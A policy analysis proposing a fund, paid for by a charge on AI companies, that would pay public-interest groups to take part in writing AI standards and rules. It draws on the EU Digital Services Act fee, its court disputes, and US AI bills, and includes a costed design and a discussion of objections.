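*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards, MONITOR would require approval before a model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford mention no payment for public participation in any of the bills.

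A short comparison could miss a clause in a long bill, but public-interest groups do not seem to have made intervenor funding a priority either. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, sent the Senate their minimum demands. They wanted binding safety standards set by government, compulsory independent evaluation, and no federal override of stronger state laws. They did not ask for money to take part in writing the standards, though several of them would be obvious candidates to receive it. Perhaps they thought a request for funding would weaken a letter about catastrophic risk.

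Congress already has draft wording for charging AI companies. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, and let it charge fees to large frontier developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Setting aside 2% of the authorised sum would give participants $2 million a year. The FRONTIER Act would add a public registry of developers, according to the same office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The registry could serve as a list of companies to charge.

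The SAFE AI Act would have to include a clause on paying intervenors from the start. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, and the regulator would probably write many of its rules during that time. After the appeal court rulings on agency funding, the regulator could hardly pay anyone without express permission.

### The EU's fee on large platforms

The EU already charges large technology companies for the cost of supervising them. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission estimates its supervision costs for the coming year and divides them among the largest platforms and search engines by number of users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income.

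In 2025 the European Commission charged providers €54.8 million in Digital Services Act (DSA) fees for 2026, and all of them paid on time, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). With 24 services designated that December, the average was about €2.3 million per service. Meta, which has several designated services, expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

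Hardly any of this money reaches public-interest groups. The European Commission spent €42.6 million on supervision in 2025, half of it on staff. Outside experts received €3.55 million, nearly all of which went to IT contractors. Workshops and conferences with stakeholders cost €40,000, about a thousandth of the total. The fee does not cover most rule-writing either. The Commission paid for outside help with its guidelines on protecting children online from the general EU budget. A fund for public participation in AI rules would therefore need its own legal basis, and the AI Act has no comparable annual fee to build on.

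The fee has also led to lawsuits. The Commission counted each platform's users using estimates from two data companies, SensorTower and Similarweb (*TikTok Technology v Commission*, 2025). It attached the method to its individual decisions on what each company owed. On 10 September 2025 the EU General Court annulled the decisions setting Meta's and TikTok's fees for 2023. It held that the counting method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the Commission adopts under powers from Parliament and Council.

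The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay. It kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after its judgments become final so that the Commission could adopt the method properly, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025). In March 2026, both cases were under appeal and were among eleven pending over the fee. Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat also object to the use of group-wide profits and user numbers, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

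An AI fee could avoid some of these arguments if the law itself set the formula and used figures that companies already have to report. Turnover would work better than user numbers, because other firms build models into their own products, which makes end users hard to count. Turnover would also work better than profit. Under the platform law's cap, a company that makes a loss pays nothing, so even a large AI developer could escape the charge if it spent more than it earned.

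The European Commission may not want another fee. In July 2025, it had no plans to charge one under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

### A worked design

Suppose the EU set up a three-year fund to pay for one full-time AI specialist at each of 12 public-interest organisations. At €125,000 per specialist, including overheads, the annual budget would look like this.

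| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Advance payments | €100,000 per organisation, in quarterly instalments | €1,200,000 |
| Contribution payments | Up to €25,000 per organisation, after a yearly review | €300,000 |
| Administration | 10% of the payments | €150,000 |
| **Total** | | **€1,650,000** |

The cost per specialist is realistic. The Commission's average cost for a contract employee was €126,839 in 2025, including buildings and IT, though it was €237,657 for officials and temporary staff.

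The advance covers the specialist's salary, so nobody would lose their job over a bad review. The contribution payment covers overheads. If the fund made this payment two months after the end of each year, an organisation would have to cover at most about €29,000 itself at any time, which is 14 months of overheads. In California, Small Business Utility Advocates waited 58 months for its first payment.

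An independent board like Michigan's would choose the organisations and review their work. For a code of practice, it would ask the chairs which submissions they had found useful. For a standard, it would send an assessor to read the confidential comments. An organisation would lose the contribution payment if it missed most meetings, but not if it argued well and its position was rejected. Any money left over would reduce the next year's charge, as it does under the platform fee.

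The charge depends on how many companies pay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. By September 2026, 22 companies had signed all or part of the general-purpose code.

| Companies paying | Charge per company a year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | €330,000 | €990,000 |
| 10 | €165,000 | €495,000 |
| 22 | €75,000 | €225,000 |

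Even the highest charge is only 3% of the platform fee that Meta expected for 2024. A flat charge would be simple, but €75,000 could hurt a small developer, so the law would need a turnover threshold. With only five companies paying, the fund would lose a fifth of its income if one of them left the EU or went bankrupt, so it would need a reserve.

Twelve specialists would be about ten times the capacity estimated earlier for ANEC, ETUC and the environmental body ECOS on their EU grants. Whether that is enough depends on how much each group tries to follow. ANEC and BEUC estimated that one organisation would need three full-time experts for the AI Act standards alone, since each working group could meet twice a week. ETUC's expert told the Ada Lovelace Institute that a single standard took him two to ten hours a month. At ten hours a month, ten standards would take 1,200 hours a year, less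 than one full-time post. On either estimate, six of the 12 specialists could cover the standards by dividing them among themselves, leaving the other six for codes, guidelines and national committees.

Three years is much shorter than the 86 months from JTC 21's start to the last high-risk rules. The board should therefore decide on renewals at the end of the second year, so that specialists know a year in advance whether they will still have a job.

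A new law would also take time. The EU took almost 17 months to adopt the current standardisation regulation, so a fund proposed in early 2027 might not start until the second half of 2028, when the AI Act's last high-risk rules take effect. It would miss the first versions of most standards and could help mainly with revisions, the codes, and standards the Commission has yet to request. Companies could pay in voluntarily before then, but they could stop whenever a group displeased them.

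### Objections to charging AI companies

Companies would object to paying for lobbying against themselves. They could point to the dispute over EU grants to environmental groups, and in the US they could argue that the charge forces them to support speech they disagree with. The usual reply is that the fund would pay for evidence on a draft and not for political campaigns. That distinction is clear for a comment on how to calculate an error rate, but less clear for a comment on how large a gap between men and women is acceptable, which is a political question even in a technical clause. A ban on using the money to approach members of Parliament would be easy to enforce, but the companies' own standards staff face no such limit, so a fair rule would let groups approach members with other money.

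People would also disagree about who counts as a public-interest group. ANEC and BEUC's criteria would exclude Small Business Standards, whose members sell products, and probably admit Algorithm Audit. But they do not settle whether to admit a safety group that depends on money from a foundation's shares in Anthropic, or a professor whose laboratory has a Google grant. ANEC and BEUC would let the Commission draw up the list, so an institution that the groups may need to criticise would decide which of them qualify.

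An independent board would be better placed to choose, provided it published its reasons and every applicant's funders. It could also reserve three of the 12 places for organisations that had never received EU funding, since a fund that rewards experience will otherwise keep going to the same groups. Rules that look neutral can also exclude organisations. CEN and CENELEC require liaison organisations to have representatives in at least four countries, and fewer than a quarter of the groups the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed met that condition.

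Industry might also say that more participants would slow down standards that are already late. Filip, one participant giving his own view, agreed that inclusion makes consensus take longer but thought the result was worth it and more likely to last. JTC 21 missed its deadlines with few civil society members, so they can't be the main cause of the delays. Poor drafts also cause delays. Between 2016 and 2020, the Commission's consultants gave a positive assessment to only 28% of the draft harmonised standards they checked, according to figures that ANEC and BEUC cite. Better-staffed critics might catch some of these faults earlier, but nobody has shown that they do.

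The hardest objection to answer is that the groups would come to depend on the regulator. A separate board and a charge outside the yearly budget would protect their funding from officials they had annoyed. Three-year awards would let them criticise the AI Office without risking next year's salaries. Legislators could still abolish the fund, and a group with one specialist and no other income might well become cautious as renewal approached. The board could require each organisation to raise part of its budget elsewhere, as the EU does with the finance watchdogs it funds, but that would shut out the groups with the fewest other donors.
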